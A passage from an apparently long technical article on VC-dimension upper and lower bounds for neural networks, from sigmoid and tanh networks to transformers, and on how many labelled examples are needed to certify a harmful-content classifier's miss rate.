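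In many variables, Khovanskii also removes the exponentials one at a time. Each removal adds a polynomial equation whose degree can be about twice the previous one's. After all q exponentials are removed, only polynomial equations remain, and by Bézout's theorem the number of isolated solutions is at most the product of their degrees. The repeated doubling contributes a factor of 1 × 2 × 4 × … × 2^(q−1) = 2^(q(q−1)/2) to that product.

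The form that Karpinski and Macintyre use covers m equations of degrees d₁, …, d_m that contain q exponentials of linear functions. If the solutions form a smooth set of dimension r, the number of connected pieces is at most

2^(q(q−1)/2) · d₁⋯d_m · S^r · [(r + 1)S − r]^q, where S = d₁ + … + d_m + r + 1.

A network with several layers does not fit this form directly because some of its exponents contain exponentials. Karpinski and Macintyre therefore introduce two new variables for each unit on each input in the intersection. The variable z stands for the unit's weighted sum and y for its output, and the equation y·(1 + e^(−z)) = 1 links them, so every exponent is now a single variable. The weights determine the values of the new variables, so adding them does not change the number of connected pieces.

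Each of the k units contributes one exponential per input, and an intersection involves at most W inputs, so q = Wk. The main term of log₂B is then Wk(Wk − 1)/2. The VC bound doubles this to Wk(Wk − 1), which is just under (Wk)². All other terms are at most of order Wk·log(Wk), so the VC dimension of a sigmoid network is at most of order (Wk)².

The abstract of the 1995 paper calls the bound quadratic in the number of weights W, which is correct if the number of units k stays fixed. In general k can grow with W, but every unit has at least one weight of its own, so k is at most W and the bound is at most of order W⁴.

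How fast the bound grows with W depends on the network's shape. In a fully connected network of fixed depth whose layers and input all have the same width, k grows like the square root of W, so (Wk)² grows like W³. Widening the tanh probe adds 4,098 weights for each new hidden unit, so k grows in proportion to W and the bound grows like W⁴. But because k is only about W/4,000, the bound is about W⁴ divided by 16 million.

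Karpinski and Macintyre attribute the large factor 2^(q(q−1)/2) to removing exponentials one at a time. They suspected that removing them all at once would reduce the factor to the order of q^q, which would give a VC bound of order Wk·log(Wk).

### Pfaffian functions

The proof uses little about the exponential apart from its derivative, so it extends to a large family called Pfaffian functions. A Pfaffian chain is a list of functions f₁, …, f_q in which every partial derivative of each function is a polynomial in the variables, that function and the functions before it. A Pfaffian function is a polynomial in the variables and the functions in such a chain. Khovanskii's theorem bounds the number of solutions of equations between Pfaffian functions in terms of the length of the chain and the degrees of the polynomials.

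The sigmoid forms a chain of length one, because σ′ = σ − σ², and so does tanh, whose derivative is 1 − tanh². The arctangent needs a chain of length two, which starts with its derivative, 1/(1 + x²). Neither the sine nor the cosine can start a chain, because the derivative of each involves the other. Yarotsky notes that the sine is nevertheless Pfaffian on any bounded interval, with a complexity that depends on the interval's length. A sine classifier therefore has finite VC dimension if both its frequency and its inputs are bounded. The unrestricted classifier has infinite VC dimension because its frequencies or inputs are unlimited.

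For an activation that belongs to a chain of length q, the main term of the bound is (Wkq)². The degree of the polynomials adds only logarithmic factors. Replacing tanh (q = 1) with the arctangent (q = 2) quadruples the main term without changing the number of weights.

The choice of chain also affects the constant. Tepakbong, Fan and colleagues (2026) restate the proof for tanh networks in modern notation in *H²(Ω) A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs Solving Elliptic Dirichlet Problems*. Their chain includes both the weighted sum and the output of every hidden unit, which makes it about twice as long as necessary. The extra length doesn't matter for their purpose because they need only the rate of growth, but it would raise the bound for the tanh probe to about 1.1 × 10^15.

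The 1997 bound still affects new results. In their paper on networks that solve differential equations, Tepakbong and colleagues obtain a somewhat slower guaranteed rate of convergence for tanh networks than related work does for piecewise polynomial activations, and they attribute the difference to the larger VC bound. The slower guaranteed rate does not show that tanh networks learn more slowly in practice.

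The method extends to other architectures. D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli (2024), in *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions*, prove a bound of order W⁴N² for networks that process graphs with up to N nodes. They also list a bound of the same order, from earlier work, for recurrent networks that process sequences of length N.

### Tanh and sigmoid networks have the same VC dimension

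The identity tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1 carries Karpinski and Macintyre's bound for the sigmoid over to the tanh probe. If a unit multiplies the outputs of several tanh units by weights wᵢ and adds a bias b, then

Σ wᵢ·tanh(zᵢ) + b = Σ 2wᵢ·σ(2zᵢ) + (b − Σ wᵢ).

Converting the tanh probe means doubling every hidden-layer weight and bias, doubling the output weights, and subtracting the sum of the old output weights from the output bias. The same conversion works layer by layer in deeper networks.

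The conversion is reversible, so every sigmoid network of a given layered shape corresponds to exactly one tanh network of that shape. The two classes therefore produce the same labellings and have the same VC dimension. This requires that every unit after the first layer has its own adjustable bias and that the weights have no size limit, because the doubling could take a weight over such a limit.

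### The bound for the tanh probe

Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett give a version with explicit constants as Theorem 8.13 of their textbook *Neural Network Learning* (1999). For a network with W weights and k computing units, in which every unit except the thresholded output unit uses the sigmoid,

VCdim ≤ (Wk)² + 11Wk·log₂(18Wk²).

The tanh probe has W = 262,273 and k = 65, so Wk = 17,047,745. The two terms are

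(Wk)² ≈ 2.906 × 10^14

11Wk·log₂(18Wk²) ≈ 11 × 17,047,745 × 34.2 ≈ 6.4 × 10^9.

The second term adds about 0.002%, so the bound is 2.9 × 10^14, or roughly a billion times the number of weights. The 1997 formula, with polynomials of degree 2, gives the same first four digits. Half of the bound comes from simplifying the counting inequality into a formula. Solving 2^V ≤ B·(2eV/W)^W numerically for V gives about 1.45 × 10^14. This is still about 35 billion times the VC dimension of the linear probe, although the tanh probe has only 64 times as many weights.

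### Other activations

The bound is large mainly because of the activation function. Labellings are much simpler to count for threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. In a threshold network with the tanh probe's shape, each hidden unit is a linear classifier with 4,097 weights. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it can label m inputs in at most (em/4,097)^4,097 ways. The output unit receives only the hidden units' labels, so the whole network can label the inputs in at most as many ways as the product of the counts for all 65 units. If the network shatters m inputs, 2^m cannot exceed that product, so m is at most 2.9 million.

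ReLU units output z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. They pass on real numbers, but the possible sign patterns of the network's output can still be counted. Once we fix which hidden units are active on which inputs, the output on each input is a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights. Warren's result, in the form Tepakbong and colleagues quote, implies that m such polynomials have at most 2·(4em/W)^W different sign patterns. Multiplying this by the number of ways to choose the active units gives a limit of about 5.1 million for the same shape. In a deeper network the argument repeats layer by layer, which is why the depth L appears in the general bound.

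| Activation | Growth of the proved upper bound | Bound for the tanh probe's shape |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | W·log W | 2.9 million |
| ReLU, with L layers | W·L·log W | 5.1 million |
| Sigmoid or tanh | (Wk)², at most W⁴ | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| Arctangent | (Wk)², at most W⁴ | 1.2 × 10^15 |

The first two numbers come from solving the counting inequalities numerically and the last two from the leading terms of the formulas, but a factor of two hardly matters here. Replacing ReLU with tanh raises the proved bound by a factor of more than 50 million. The true VC dimension probably doesn't change that much. D'Inverno and colleagues think the difference probably reflects the limits of current mathematics, since tight bounds are harder to prove for Pfaffian functions. Some of the difference from threshold networks is real, though, because some sigmoid networks have a VC dimension at least of order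 W².

### Inputs with finite precision

All of these theorems allow the inputs to be any real numbers, but a computer stores each activation with a fixed number of bits. Restricting the inputs to a finite set of values gives a much smaller bound for networks with one hidden layer. *The VC Dimension and Pseudodimension of Two-Layer Neural Networks with Discrete Inputs* (Bartlett and Williamson, 1996) shows that if the inputs to such a sigmoid network are whole numbers between −D and D, the number of training examples needed grows no faster than W·log(WD). The best earlier bound for these networks was of order W⁴.

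Khovanskii's theorem is no longer necessary when the inputs are whole numbers, because the exponentials can be turned into polynomials. If x₁ is a whole number, then e^(−w₁x₁) is a whole-number power of e^(−w₁). We can treat e^(−w₁) as a new variable u₁, and do the same for the other hidden weights and biases. Multiplying out the fractions turns the condition "the output is positive" into a polynomial inequality in the new variables. Its degree is very high, but the polynomial count depends only on the logarithm of the degree.

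This applies to the tanh probe because every number in a 16-bit floating-point format is a whole-number multiple of one tiny unit, and dividing the inputs by that unit only rescales the hidden weights. In the standard half-precision format, D is about 2^40, and the polynomial count gives a VC dimension of at most about 18 million. The bfloat16 format covers a much wider range, so D is about 2^261 and the limit rises to about 76 million. Both limits are millions of times smaller than 2.9 × 10^14, for the same network and with no restriction on its weights. The argument does not apply to networks with two or more hidden layers, because the second hidden layer receives sigmoid outputs, which are not whole-number multiples of any fixed unit.

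## The lower bound and the gap that remains

An upper bound of order W⁴ leaves open whether any sigmoid network has a VC dimension that large. In the early 1990s it was still possible that every sigmoid network had a VC dimension near W·log W, as threshold networks do. Koiran and Sontag (1995), in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, ruled this out by constructing sigmoid networks whose VC dimension grows in proportion to W². For the worst architectures, the growth rate therefore lies between W² and W⁴.

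### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

A real-valued weight can have any number of binary digits, and each digit can store one label. Koiran and Sontag use n weights with n digits each, which is enough for n² labels. The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to n² − 1, and for each input the network finds and outputs the digit that stores its label. The digits can be chosen to store any labelling of the n² inputs, so the network shatters them.

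The first version of the network has threshold units, which compute H(z) = 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and linear units, which output their weighted sum unchanged. It works in four steps.

1. Write the input u as nx + y, where x and y are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. For each k, threshold units test whether u lies between nk and nk + n − 1. The k that passes is x, and y is u − nx.
2. Look up the weight w_y by computing w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)·H(y − 1/2) + (w₂ − w₁)·H(y − 3/2) + …. The terms with y ≥ 1, y ≥ 2 and so on switch on one after another, and their sum is w_y.
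3. Extract the digits of w_y. The first digit of a number v between 0 and 1 is H(v − 1/2). Subtracting that digit from 2v leaves the number formed by the remaining digits, and the same operation then gives the next one.
4. Output digit number x + 1. This requires multiplying digits by 0 or 1, which a linear unit cannot do, but when a and b are both 0 or 1 their product is H(a + b − 1.5).

With n = 3, three weights store the labels of nine inputs. In this example, 1 stands for harmful and 0 for harmless.

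| Weight | Binary | Decimal | Labels stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | 0.101 | 0.625 | input 0: 1, input 3: 0, input 6: 1 |
| w₁ | 0.011 | 0.375 | input 1: 0, input 4: 1, input 7: 1 |
| w₂ | 0.110 | 0.75 | input 2: 1, input 5: 1, input 8: 0 |

For input 7, x = 2 and y = 1, so the network looks up w₁ = 0.375. This is below 0.5, so the first digit is 0 and the remainder is 0.75. The second digit is 1, with remainder 0.5, and the third digit is 1. The network outputs the third digit and flags the input. Lowering w₁ to 0.25, which is 0.010 in binary, changes only the label of input 7. Each of the three weights has eight possible values, so there are 8³ = 512 settings, one for each of the 2⁹ labellings.

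### From threshold units to sigmoid units

A sigmoid unit can approximate both a threshold unit and a linear unit. If ε is small, σ(z/ε) is almost exactly 0 or 1 unless z is very close to 0. Near zero the sigmoid curve is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, so 4(σ(εz) − 1/2)/ε is close to z. With z = 0.375 and ε = 0.01, the error is less than one millionth. Neighbouring weights and biases absorb the scaling factors and constants.

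Both imitations are approximate, but shattering involves only finitely many inputs and labellings. Koiran and Sontag shift the thresholds slightly so that no threshold unit receives exactly 0. A small enough ε keeps every intermediate value close enough to the original that no label changes. The same argument works for any activation that levels off at two different values and has a nonzero slope somewhere, so it covers tanh. The argument also needs weights with as many digits as the construction stores, and limited precision rules out such weights for large n.

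Koiran and Sontag count 8n weights for the first step and 19n − 13 for the other three, about 27n in total. For n = 3, the construction uses 68 weights to shatter nine points, far more than a linear classifier would need. The sigmoid version may need an extra constant term at each unit, which at most doubles the count to about 54n. These architectures therefore have a VC dimension of at least about (W/54)², which exceeds W only when W is above 2,916.

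*Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov, 1998) improves the constant by storing M digits in each of N weights and using only about 10M more weights to read them. Using half of the network's W weights for storage gives a VC dimension of about W²/40. For a network with as many weights as the tanh probe, that is 1.7 billion, compared with 24 million from the 1995 count.

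### Why depth matters

Some architectures have a quadratic VC dimension, as these theorems show, but others do not. For example, suppose a deep network on 4,096 activations has only one sigmoid unit in each layer. Each unit after the first applies an increasing or decreasing function to a single number, so the network can only threshold the first unit's weighted sum. Its VC dimension is 4,097, however many layers it has.

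The quadratic constructions need many layers because they extract the digits one at a time. To shatter 1.7 billion points with 262,273 weights, Bartlett and colleagues' network needs about 26,000 layers. More generally, for L layers and W weights, with W at least 10L − 14, their theorem gives an architecture with VC dimension at least ⌊L/2⌋·⌊W/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. With two layers, as in the tanh probe, this bound is only about W/2.

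*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) gives upper and lower bounds for ReLU networks that both grow as W·L·log W at every depth likely to occur in practice, so depth accounts for almost all of the growth beyond W·log W. No comparable upper bound is known for sigmoid networks. The VC dimension of a shallow sigmoid network might grow like that of a shallow ReLU network, but the proved upper bound of order (Wk)² does not get smaller when the depth is fixed.

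### One hidden layer and the tanh probe

Some shallow networks have a VC dimension slightly above the number of weights. Maass (1994) disproved a popular conjecture by finding threshold networks with two hidden layers whose VC dimension grows as W·log W. Bartlett and colleagues credit Akito Sakurai with showing the same growth for one hidden layer and real-valued inputs. These results also hold for sigmoid networks because sigmoid units can approximate threshold units. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) lists a lower bound of W·log W and an upper bound of (Wk)² for one hidden layer of sigmoid units with real inputs.

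A direct construction gives an explicit lower bound for the tanh probe. It uses 64 groups of 4,096 inputs each. In group j, the first activation equals j, and the other 4,095 activations are all 0 or have a single 1 among 0s.

We now treat the 64 hidden units as threshold units. With a large weight on the first activation and a suitable bias, hidden unit j outputs 0 on every group before group j and 1 on every group after it. Within group j, the unit's other weights and its bias can produce any labelling, just as a linear classifier on 4,095 inputs can shatter 4,096 points. The output unit adds the hidden outputs with alternating signs, starting with a plus, and flags the input if the total exceeds 1/2. On group j, the earlier units contribute a fixed total of 0 or 1 and the later units contribute 0, so hidden unit j alone determines the label.

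The network therefore shatters 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 inputs. Tanh units can replace its threshold units on this finite set without extra weights, because every unit in the tanh probe already has a bias. The tanh probe's VC dimension is at least 262,144, only 129 less than its number of weights. These inputs are whole numbers no larger than 64, which 16-bit formats store exactly, so the lower bound also holds for 16-bit activations.

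| Inputs to the tanh probe | VC dimension at least | VC dimension at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any real numbers | 262,144 | 1.45 × 10^14 |
| bfloat16 numbers | 262,144 | about 76 million |
| Half-precision numbers | 262,144 | about 18 million |

The upper bound is about 550 million times the lower bound for real inputs, but only about 70 times for half-precision inputs. Huang and Li find the same pattern in general. For one hidden layer of sigmoid units and whole-number inputs of bounded size, which in their case count how often each symbol occurs in a sequence, the lower bound is of order W and matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Their method also gives sample sizes that grow nearly in proportion to W for SiLU and QuickGELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU.

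The lower bound limits how far a tighter upper bound on the VC dimension could improve the certificate. Even if someone proved that the tanh probe's VC dimension is exactly 262,144, certifying a 1% miss rate would still take about 730 million harmful examples, using the bound for a perfect fit and solving it numerically as for the linear probe.

### The gap between W² and W⁴

The gap between the bounds is largest for deep networks. The 26,000-layer network of Bartlett and colleagues has about 39,000 units, so its upper bound, (Wk)², is about 10^20, while its proved lower bound is 1.7 × 10^9.

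In *Bounding VC-Dimension for Neural Networks*, Karpinski and Macintyre expected to replace the main term Wk(Wk − 1) with Wk, which would leave a bound of order Wk·log(Wk). They had a method, going back to G. H. Hardy, that makes the term linear in k for networks with a single weight. Since k is at most W, the new bound would exceed order W² by at most a logarithmic factor and would nearly match Koiran and Sontag's lower bound. Apart from that factor, it would have the same form as a bound in the 2017 paper on piecewise linear networks, which is proportional to the number of weights times the number of units, so sigmoid networks would be hardly worse than ReLU networks by this measure.

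An improvement would have to come from a more accurate count of the connected pieces of intersecting surfaces in weight space. For a problem with q exponentials, the main term in Khovanskii's bound on the base-2 logarithm of that count is q²/2. The digit-storing networks show that the logarithm cannot always be much smaller than q. The network of Bartlett and colleagues has about 10 billion exponentials in the worst intersection, and the counting inequality of Karpinski and Macintyre implies that the logarithm is at least about q/6. For such networks, the logarithm therefore grows somewhere between linearly and quadratically in q.

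Work in 2026 suggests that the q² term could be improved, but has not yet improved it. Lotz and Natarajan (2026), in *Khovanskiĭ's Bézout-type Theorem for Pfaffian Functions*, give a shorter, self-contained proof of Khovanskii's theorem and sharpen one of its factors, but leave the factor that produces the q² term unchanged. Bickerton, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterwise Sharpness of Khovanskii's Bézout-type Bound for Pfaffian Functions*, test each parameter separately and show that the theorem's dependence on the degrees of the polynomials is essentially optimal. They judge its dependence on the length of the Pfaffian chain, which produces the q² term, to be "likely far from optimal".

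One of their constructions gives functions with at least α^s zeros, where s is the chain's length and α is the degree of the equations that define it. The logarithm of α^s grows linearly in s, whereas the logarithm of Khovanskii's bound grows as s². This is evidence that the bound is loose, but functions with more zeros may still exist. Even if some Pfaffian functions reach the bound, sigmoid networks might not, because they produce only a special kind of Pfaffian equation.

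*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) still gives (Wk)² as the upper bound for general sigmoid networks. It narrows a related gap for networks with one hidden layer that compute the selection function, which takes n data bits and a position and returns the bit at that position. If a sigmoid network with s units computes this function, fixing the data bits only changes the units' biases. Adjusting at most s biases therefore produces every labelling of the n positions, so the VC dimension is at least n. The general upper bound is of order s⁴ in this case, which implies only that s is at least of order n^(1/4).

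The paper proves that a network with one hidden layer and inputs of 0 or 1 has a VC dimension of at most order s·log s when only its biases are adjusted. Selection therefore needs at least order n/log n units. At unrestricted depth, the best known networks use about √n units and the lower bound is still n^(1/4), so the gap between the second and fourth powers remains. The new VC-dimension bound does not apply to the tanh probe, because its training adjusts all the weights and its inputs are not limited to 0 and 1.

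The loose upper bound also weakens results about transformers. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (He, Jiao et al., 2026) bounds the number of transformer blocks needed to approximate every function with smoothness α on d₀ inputs to within ε. Its construction uses on the order of ε^(−d₀/α) blocks, but its lower bound, which relies on a classical VC bound, is only of order ε^(−d₀/(4α)). Ignoring constant factors, with eight inputs, α = 1 and ε = 0.1, the construction needs 100 million blocks, while the lower bound rules out only networks with fewer than 100.

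## Stored weights, frozen layers and transformers

The bounds of order W² and W⁴ allow each weight to be any real number. A deployed classifier stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, often 16. This limits the number of different networks, and counting them gives a much smaller bound on the VC dimension of sigmoid and tanh networks than Khovanskii's theorem does.

### Counting the networks a computer can store

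If each of W weights takes b bits, the weights take bW bits in total, and these have 2^(bW) possible settings. A fixed architecture therefore gives at most 2^(bW) different classifiers. Shattering V inputs requires 2^V classifiers, one for each labelling, so V is at most bW:

VCdim ≤ bW.

For the tanh probe with 16-bit weights, this stored-bits bound is 16 × 262,273, or about 4.2 million, whereas the bound for real weights is 2.9 × 10^14. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call the argument the "discretization trick" and apply it to sigmoid networks.

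The count does not depend on the activation function or the number of layers. The classifier that flags x when sin(ax) is positive has infinite VC dimension if a can be any real number, but at most 16 if a has 16 bits. The count also allows for rounding errors at each step of the computation, which the theorems about real-valued networks do not account for. It requires only that the same weights and input always produce the same classification.

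The stored-bits bound for the 16-bit tanh probe is 4.2 million, which is at most 16 times the probe's actual VC dimension. The VC dimension is at least 262,144 because the construction that shatters that many inputs works with weights that 16-bit formats store exactly.

The bound depends on the number format, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out is a weakness. Storing the same probe in 32 bits doubles the bound, even if no verdict changes. For the linear probe, the stored-bits bound is 65,552, which is 16 times the exact value of 4,097.

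Developers can also train with many bits and round the weights afterwards. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) proves that if the weights and inputs are bounded, a network with L layers needs only about L bits per weight, ignoring logarithmic factors, to keep the change in its output below any chosen limit. Even a small change can alter the classification of an input close to the decision threshold, so a certificate for the rounded network has to use the rounded network's own errors.

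### Bit extraction needs longer weights

Networks that store labels in the digits of their weights have a VC dimension of order W². This doesn't exceed the limit of bW for W weights of b bits each, because those networks need more bits per weight as they grow. The network that shatters 1.7 billion points with 262,273 weights stores about 13,000 binary digits in each of about 131,000 weights. With 16 bits per weight, no architecture of that size can shatter more than 4.2 million points.

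*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that a ReLU network can fit any labels on N well-separated points with about √N weights of about √N bits each, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also shows that a network with fewer bits per weight needs more weights, because the weights must store about N bits in total. By this rough count, a million labels fit into 1,000 weights of 1,000 bits or 62,500 weights of 16 bits.

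Their upper bound on the VC dimension is of order bW + W·log W. The W·log W term arises because the class they study includes every way of connecting the units, so a description of a network must also record its connections. The tanh probe's connections are fixed, so its bound does not need this term.

### How many examples the stored-bits bound requires

A finite list of classifiers also gives a sample size directly. With no observed errors, the union bound limits the probability of a false certificate to M·e^(−εn) for a list of M classifiers. Setting M = 2^(bW) and requiring this probability to be at most δ gives

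n ≥ (bW·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

If the classifier makes some errors, Hoeffding's inequality replaces this calculation. For one fixed classifier, the probability that the observed and true error rates differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The union bound then gives n ≥ (bW·ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²). The table uses ε = 1%, δ = 5% and 16-bit weights.

| Running example | Bits in the weights | Harmful examples, no observed errors | Harmful examples, any observed miss rate to within ±1 percentage point |
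|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 65,552 | 4.5 million | 227 million |
| Tanh probe | 4.2 million | 291 million | 14.5 billion |
| Language-model classifier | 128 billion | 8.9 trillion | 444 trillion |

With no observed errors, each 16-bit weight adds about 1,109 examples to the number required, while 95% confidence adds only 300 in total. The 100,000 harmful examples of the usability test are enough for a classifier stored in 1,438 bits, or 89 weights of 16 bits. Even the linear probe has 46 times that many weights.

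For the linear probe, the finite-list bound requires 4.5 million examples and the VC bound requires 11.4 million, even though the stored-bits bound on the VC dimension is 16 times the exact value. The finite-list proof needs neither a ghost sample nor the Sauer–Shelah lemma, and avoiding both reduces the number of examples by more than the extra bits increase it. The VC bound requires fewer examples once the linear probe's weights have more than about 40 bits each. For the same reason, treating the tanh probe's 4.2 million bits as a VC dimension and using the VC bound would raise the requirement from 291 million examples to about 11.7 billion.

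Zhao interprets such bounds as a form of Occam's razor. A classifier with a short description can't encode many arbitrary labels, so if it fits far more labels than its description has bits, it has probably found a real pattern. A linear probe with 16-bit weights offers no such evidence when it fits 10,000 examples, because it has more than six bits for every label.

The developer must fix the list of possible classifiers before drawing the sample, but can then choose any classifier on it. Training from 100 random starting points and keeping the best result requires no extra examples, because every result is already on the list. Choosing among several architectures lengthens the list, but requires few extra examples. Even if each of Reflection AI's 648 configurations had a different architecture, the choice would add only log₂ 648 ≈ 9.3 bits to the bit count of the largest one, which would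 require about 650 more examples.

### Frozen models, adapters and prompts

The linear probe's classifications depend on its own 4,097 weights and on the billions of weights in the language model that produces the activations. If the language model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the probe trains, only the probe's weights count toward the union bound. This is because the bound covers every classifier that training on the labelled sample could produce, and all of these share the same language model. In the bound, the frozen model is a fixed function that turns a text into 4,096 numbers.

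This reasoning requires that the frozen weights do not depend on the labelled sample. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a classifier chosen before the sample is drawn, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David stress. If the language model saw the labelled examples during pretraining, it may have memorised some of them, and the probe could then do better on the sample than on new inputs. Public data sets carry this risk because developers pretrain language models on text from the web. A developer who cannot rule it out has to either use examples collected after pretraining ended or count the language model's weights too, which brings the requirement back to trillions of examples.

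Using the sample to choose where to attach the probe also increases the number of examples required, but only slightly. Choosing the best of 32 layers adds five bits, or about 350 examples.

A low-rank adapter changes the language model itself by adding the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Training adjusts only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 8, they measure 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096 and have 65,536 weights in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. One such adapter in each of 32 layers gives about 2.1 million trainable weights. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, certifying a 1% miss rate would take about 2.3 billion harmful examples. This is almost 4,000 times fewer than for training all 8 billion weights, but still 23,000 times the limit in the usability test.

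Some developers freeze every weight and change only the prompt, for example by rewording the policy that the classifier reads. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with a counting argument. A prompt of m tokens from a vocabulary of K tokens has K^m possible wordings, so the resulting classifiers have a VC dimension of at most m·log₂K. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each prompt token adds 17 to this bound.

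A prompt of 84 tokens therefore has 1,428 bits, just within the limit of 1,438. If a developer tuned only such a prompt, kept the threshold fixed, and found no misses among 100,000 harmful examples, the classifier would pass the usability test. A 500-token policy would need about 590,000 examples to pass. Some methods train a prompt made of vectors instead of words, and a single vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has almost as many bits as the linear probe.

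### Transformers with hard attention

The stored-bits bound for a fully trained language-model classifier is 128 billion. Theorems about real-valued transformers could in principle give a smaller limit, as the exact VC dimension does for the linear probe. These theorems have to deal with attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens. At each position, an attention head computes a score for every position it can read. It converts the scores s₁, …, s_T into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of vectors computed at those positions. The usual conversion is the softmax, which gives position j the weight

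e^(s_j)/(e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_T)).

When softmax attention covers only two positions, with scores s₁ and s₂, the first position's weight is σ(s₁ − s₂), which is a sigmoid unit. A transformer with softmax attention can therefore simulate sigmoid networks, and its VC dimension is as hard to bound as theirs.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, avoid exponentials by studying hard attention, which puts all attention on the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among tied positions. For transformers with ReLU units, L layers, W weights and T tokens, they prove that the VC dimension is at most of order LW·log(TW). They also construct architectures for which it is at least of order LW·log(TW/L), so the bound is nearly tight. W excludes position encodings, the vectors that mark each token's position, because training does not change them.

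The proof of the upper bound extends the method for ReLU networks. Where a hard-attention head attends depends only on which position in each pair has the higher score. Once the outcomes of these comparisons and the set of active ReLU units are fixed, the same polynomial count applies. For an input with T positions, each head makes on the order of T³ comparisons, because each position compares about T²/2 pairs. Only the logarithm of this number enters the bound, so a longer input increases it little.

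To get the lower bound, Yang and colleagues put a table of labellings into the input. With 1,025 tokens, the table has 1,024 rows, one for every way to label ten inputs, so the network needs only a row number to produce ten labels. Each layer looks up one row for each group of inputs. The groups are handled independently and their number is proportional to W, so the total is of order LW·log T labels. The construction packs all the row numbers for one group into the digits of a single number. With 32 layers, this number needs about 350 bits, so the construction does not fit into 16-bit weights.

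For 8 billion weights, 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, LW·log₂(TW) is about 1.1 × 10^13, ignoring the unknown constant factor, which is almost 90 times the stored-bits bound. The theorem would not cover most current classifiers, because it excludes layer normalisation (a rescaling step between layers) and softmax attention.

Yang and colleagues also cover classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. If the training data include the full reasoning, T′ tokens long, the bound on the number of examples has the same form, with T + T′ in place of T. A thousand tokens of reasoning therefore barely change the number of examples required. The bound assumes that some network in the class could reproduce the reasoning exactly, which may not be true of real training data.

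### Softmax attention

Dooley and colleagues prove that, for a given transformer architecture with softmax attention, layer normalisation and ReLU units, the VC dimension is at most of order T⁴, where T is the input length. They apply Karpinski and Macintyre's general theorem, which bounds the VC dimension through the number of connected pieces in weight space. Each head in each layer computes one exponential for every pair of positions, so the number of exponentials grows as T². The main term in Khovanskii's theorem squares this number, which gives T⁴.

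The theorem treats the architecture as fixed, so the number of weights is part of the constant factor in "order T⁴". As in a sigmoid network, an intersection of surfaces in weight space can involve as many inputs as there are weights, and each input adds its own exponentials. For a transformer with 32 layers of 32 heads and 1,000 tokens, one input requires about 10^9 exponentials. With 8 billion weights, an intersection can involve about 8 × 10^18, and squaring this gives a main term of about 7 × 10^37. The stored-bits bound for the same number of 16-bit weights is 1.28 × 10^11.

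The true growth with input length could be much slower than T⁴. The best lower bound in the paper is of order T, and its construction changes only the position encodings. If these stay fixed, as in Yang and colleagues' theorem, the construction gives no lower bound.

Unlimited precision makes even a very small transformer more capable. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) gives the example of recognising palindromes, binary strings that read the same in both directions. One softmax layer can subtract the last digit from the first, the second-last from the second, and so on, and combine the differences in successive decimal places of a single number. The number is zero exactly when the string is a palindrome. The network stays the same size for strings of any length, but the number needs more digits as the string grows. If precision grows too slowly with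 string length, the layer must use longer vectors instead.

Dooley and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited precision, no transformer of fixed size can read arbitrarily deep digits of a number in its input. The depth it can reach grows at most as T⁴. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors on a real processor could in principle let a transformer get around the limit. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice because developers routinely reduce the precision of trained language models without a severe loss of accuracy.

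The finiteness theorem of Kratsios and colleagues also covers softmax transformers, but it gives no numerical bound. To prove the theorem, they treat a network as a chain of simple operations, such as matrix products, softmax attention, pooling and normalisation. Each of the standard operations is definable in an o-minimal collection of functions, and any combination of definable operations is also definable. The theorem covers recurrent networks only if they run for a fixed number of steps.

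A stored classifier has finite VC dimension because it is stored in a finite number of bits. Since this is true of every architecture, Kratsios and colleagues recommend comparing architectures by how well they suit the problem, how they scale and how easily they train. Certification requires a specific number, and for a language-model classifier with all its weights trained, the smallest these results give is 8.9 trillion examples, from the stored-bits bound.

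## Certificates from held-out examples

The stored-bits bound requires so many examples because it covers every network that training could have produced. After training, a developer needs a certificate for only one network. If the test examples did not influence which network that is, 299 examples can be enough, however many weights the network has.

### Misses as coin flips

A finished classifier either catches or misses any given harmful input, and it misses some fixed but unknown share r of the harmful inputs it receives in use. Testing it on n independent examples from that population is like flipping a coin n times, where each flip comes up "miss" with probability r. The weights, activation function and training method affect the number of misses only through r, so bounding r from the test results does not require the VC dimension.

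As in the argument for a finite list, a classifier with r at least ε catches all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. A developer who certifies a miss rate below ε only after a test without misses is therefore wrong with probability at most δ, provided that

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − ε)).

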